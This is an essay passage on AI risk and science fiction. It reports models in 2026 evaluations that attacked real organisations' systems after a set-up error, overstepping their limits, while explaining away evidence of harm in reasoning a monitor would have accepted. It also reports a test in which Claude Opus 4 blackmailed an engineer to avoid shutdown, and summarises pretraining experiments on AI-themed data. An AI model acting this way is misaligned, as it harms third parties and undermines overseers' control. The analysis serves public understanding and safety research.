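The Distraction Argument is still in use. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, says that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made things worse, and he lists real harms and risks alongside it. He may be right about the effect on public debate, but the argument is about how people should spend their time, and a danger can be both distracting and real. Marcus needs separate reasons to show that extinction is a fantasy, as does Becker, who calls AI overlords a distraction from the present.

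### Evidence from 2026

In the summer of 2026, evidence about uncontrolled AI came from computer logs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had announced that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

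Anthropic followed in September with *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth case. In each test, a model had to find secret information on a target computer in a made-up scenario. The model was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave it access, and it went on to attack real systems. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it builds into its products, as it usually does for such tests.

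Anthropic first thought that the models had simply believed what they were told. After closer study it blamed biased reasoning, in which a model explained away signs that it was on the real internet, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish the task. Researchers re-ran the worst case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with increasingly clear evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a later simulation of the same situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated.

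This is much more like Wiener's case than like a revolt. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked together or tried to evade oversight. One model stopped its attack as soon as it concluded that the systems were real, although in most re-runs it kept going. Another, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, tried to abandon the task but found no way to do so.

The instructions were also incomplete in the way Wiener worried about, because none of them specified which systems were off limits. The people in charge also learned what had happened too late. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Nothing suggests that any of the models would have resisted being turned off, but nobody knew there was a reason to turn them off. Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 records. It found the fourth in August, seven months after it happened.

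In one respect the incidents were worse than Wiener's examples. His bottle factory has no information about its owner's approaching bankruptcy, whereas Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was doing real damage and explained it away. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would also have accepted the model's reasoning that the affected systems were simulated. Anthropic searched the training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and could not identify a single root cause.

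These findings would stand even if nobody had ever written a story about a robot, but they support only some parts of the fear. Machines pursued a task too narrowly, and their makers didn't understand why, but no machine took power from anybody or improved its own design. The models were also following instructions to attack something. Anyone who argues from these findings to human extinction has to supply the many steps in between. Anthropic has an interest in how people see its models, which is one reason to look out for the results of an independent investigation it has agreed on with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

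Sacks was right in 2025 that the scenario from films had not happened, and it still hasn't. But people who feared a reckless machine more than a rebellious one can now point to some real cases.

### When machines read the stories

Language models learn from text that includes stories about HAL and Skynet and much discussion of them. If models pick up from this text how an AI is supposed to behave, the stories could help make real AI systems hostile.

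In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this by training four versions of a fairly small language model from scratch, varying only the material about AI in the training text. The first version learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers used a list of banned terms to filter out most discussion of AI, along with unflattering mentions of characters such as HAL. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus millions of computer-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a difficult choice. The AI behaves badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

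The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one, the assistant has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers or to the assistant's own values. The computer-written documents covered situations similar to some of the scenarios, but the researchers held back 1,503 scenarios that had no matching documents.

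| What the model read | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, held-back questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The models' training text clearly affected their answers, but the evidence that hostile stories make the models worse is thinner. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs raised the rate by six points on matching questions and not at all on the others. After the kind of training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, the model trained on those documents did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to train away, but they also report that other ways of adding such documents had a lasting effect.

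The experiment can't separate the effect of fiction from that of other writing about AI. The added documents included research papers, news reports and lectures as well as science fiction passages and film plots. The filter removed technical discussion of AI along with the stories. If training on text about dangerous AI does make models behave worse, Bostrom's book may contribute as much as Cameron's film.

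Anthropic's researchers have pointed more directly to fiction. In a test the company devised in 2025, a model learns that engineers plan to shut it down and has the chance to blackmail one of them. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's account for general readers. In the technical version, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that the model took the scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. They write that it "most likely" learned these expectations from science fiction. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes a broader statement in which the company blamed internet text that "portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

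They have some evidence for this. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the name allowed it to play a different character. The researchers also had a language model write stories about AIs that behave admirably, none specifically about blackmail. Training on these stories together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

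But good stories can help even if bad stories did not cause the problem, just as aspirin relieves headaches that were not caused by a lack of aspirin. Kutasov and colleagues did not test the effect of removing hostile fiction from a model's training text. They also got a large improvement from a small set of conversations in which the model advises a person with an ethical problem, which are not stories about AI. Their explanation involving science fiction is a reasonable guess that nobody has tested directly.

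Researchers can use fictional machines as bad examples. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) collects decisions made by AIs in books and uses them to test and improve the behaviour of robots. It also includes a real case, a trading program at the firm Knight Capital, which lost a fortune through a burst of unintended trades.

If stories do influence how AI models behave, fiction would affect both the fear of AI and the danger itself. This would be a problem for the debunking argument, which assumes that films would frighten people in the same way whether or not AI was dangerous. It would not make Skynet a good forecast, because the effects found so far are on answers to test questions and on behaviour in staged scenarios.

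It would not be a good reason to stop writing about dangerous machines, either. Technical warnings are part of the same training text, and people need to be able to read them. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, removing most discussion of AI reduced bad choices from 45% to 31%. Keeping all of it and adding examples of well-behaved machines reduced them to 9%.
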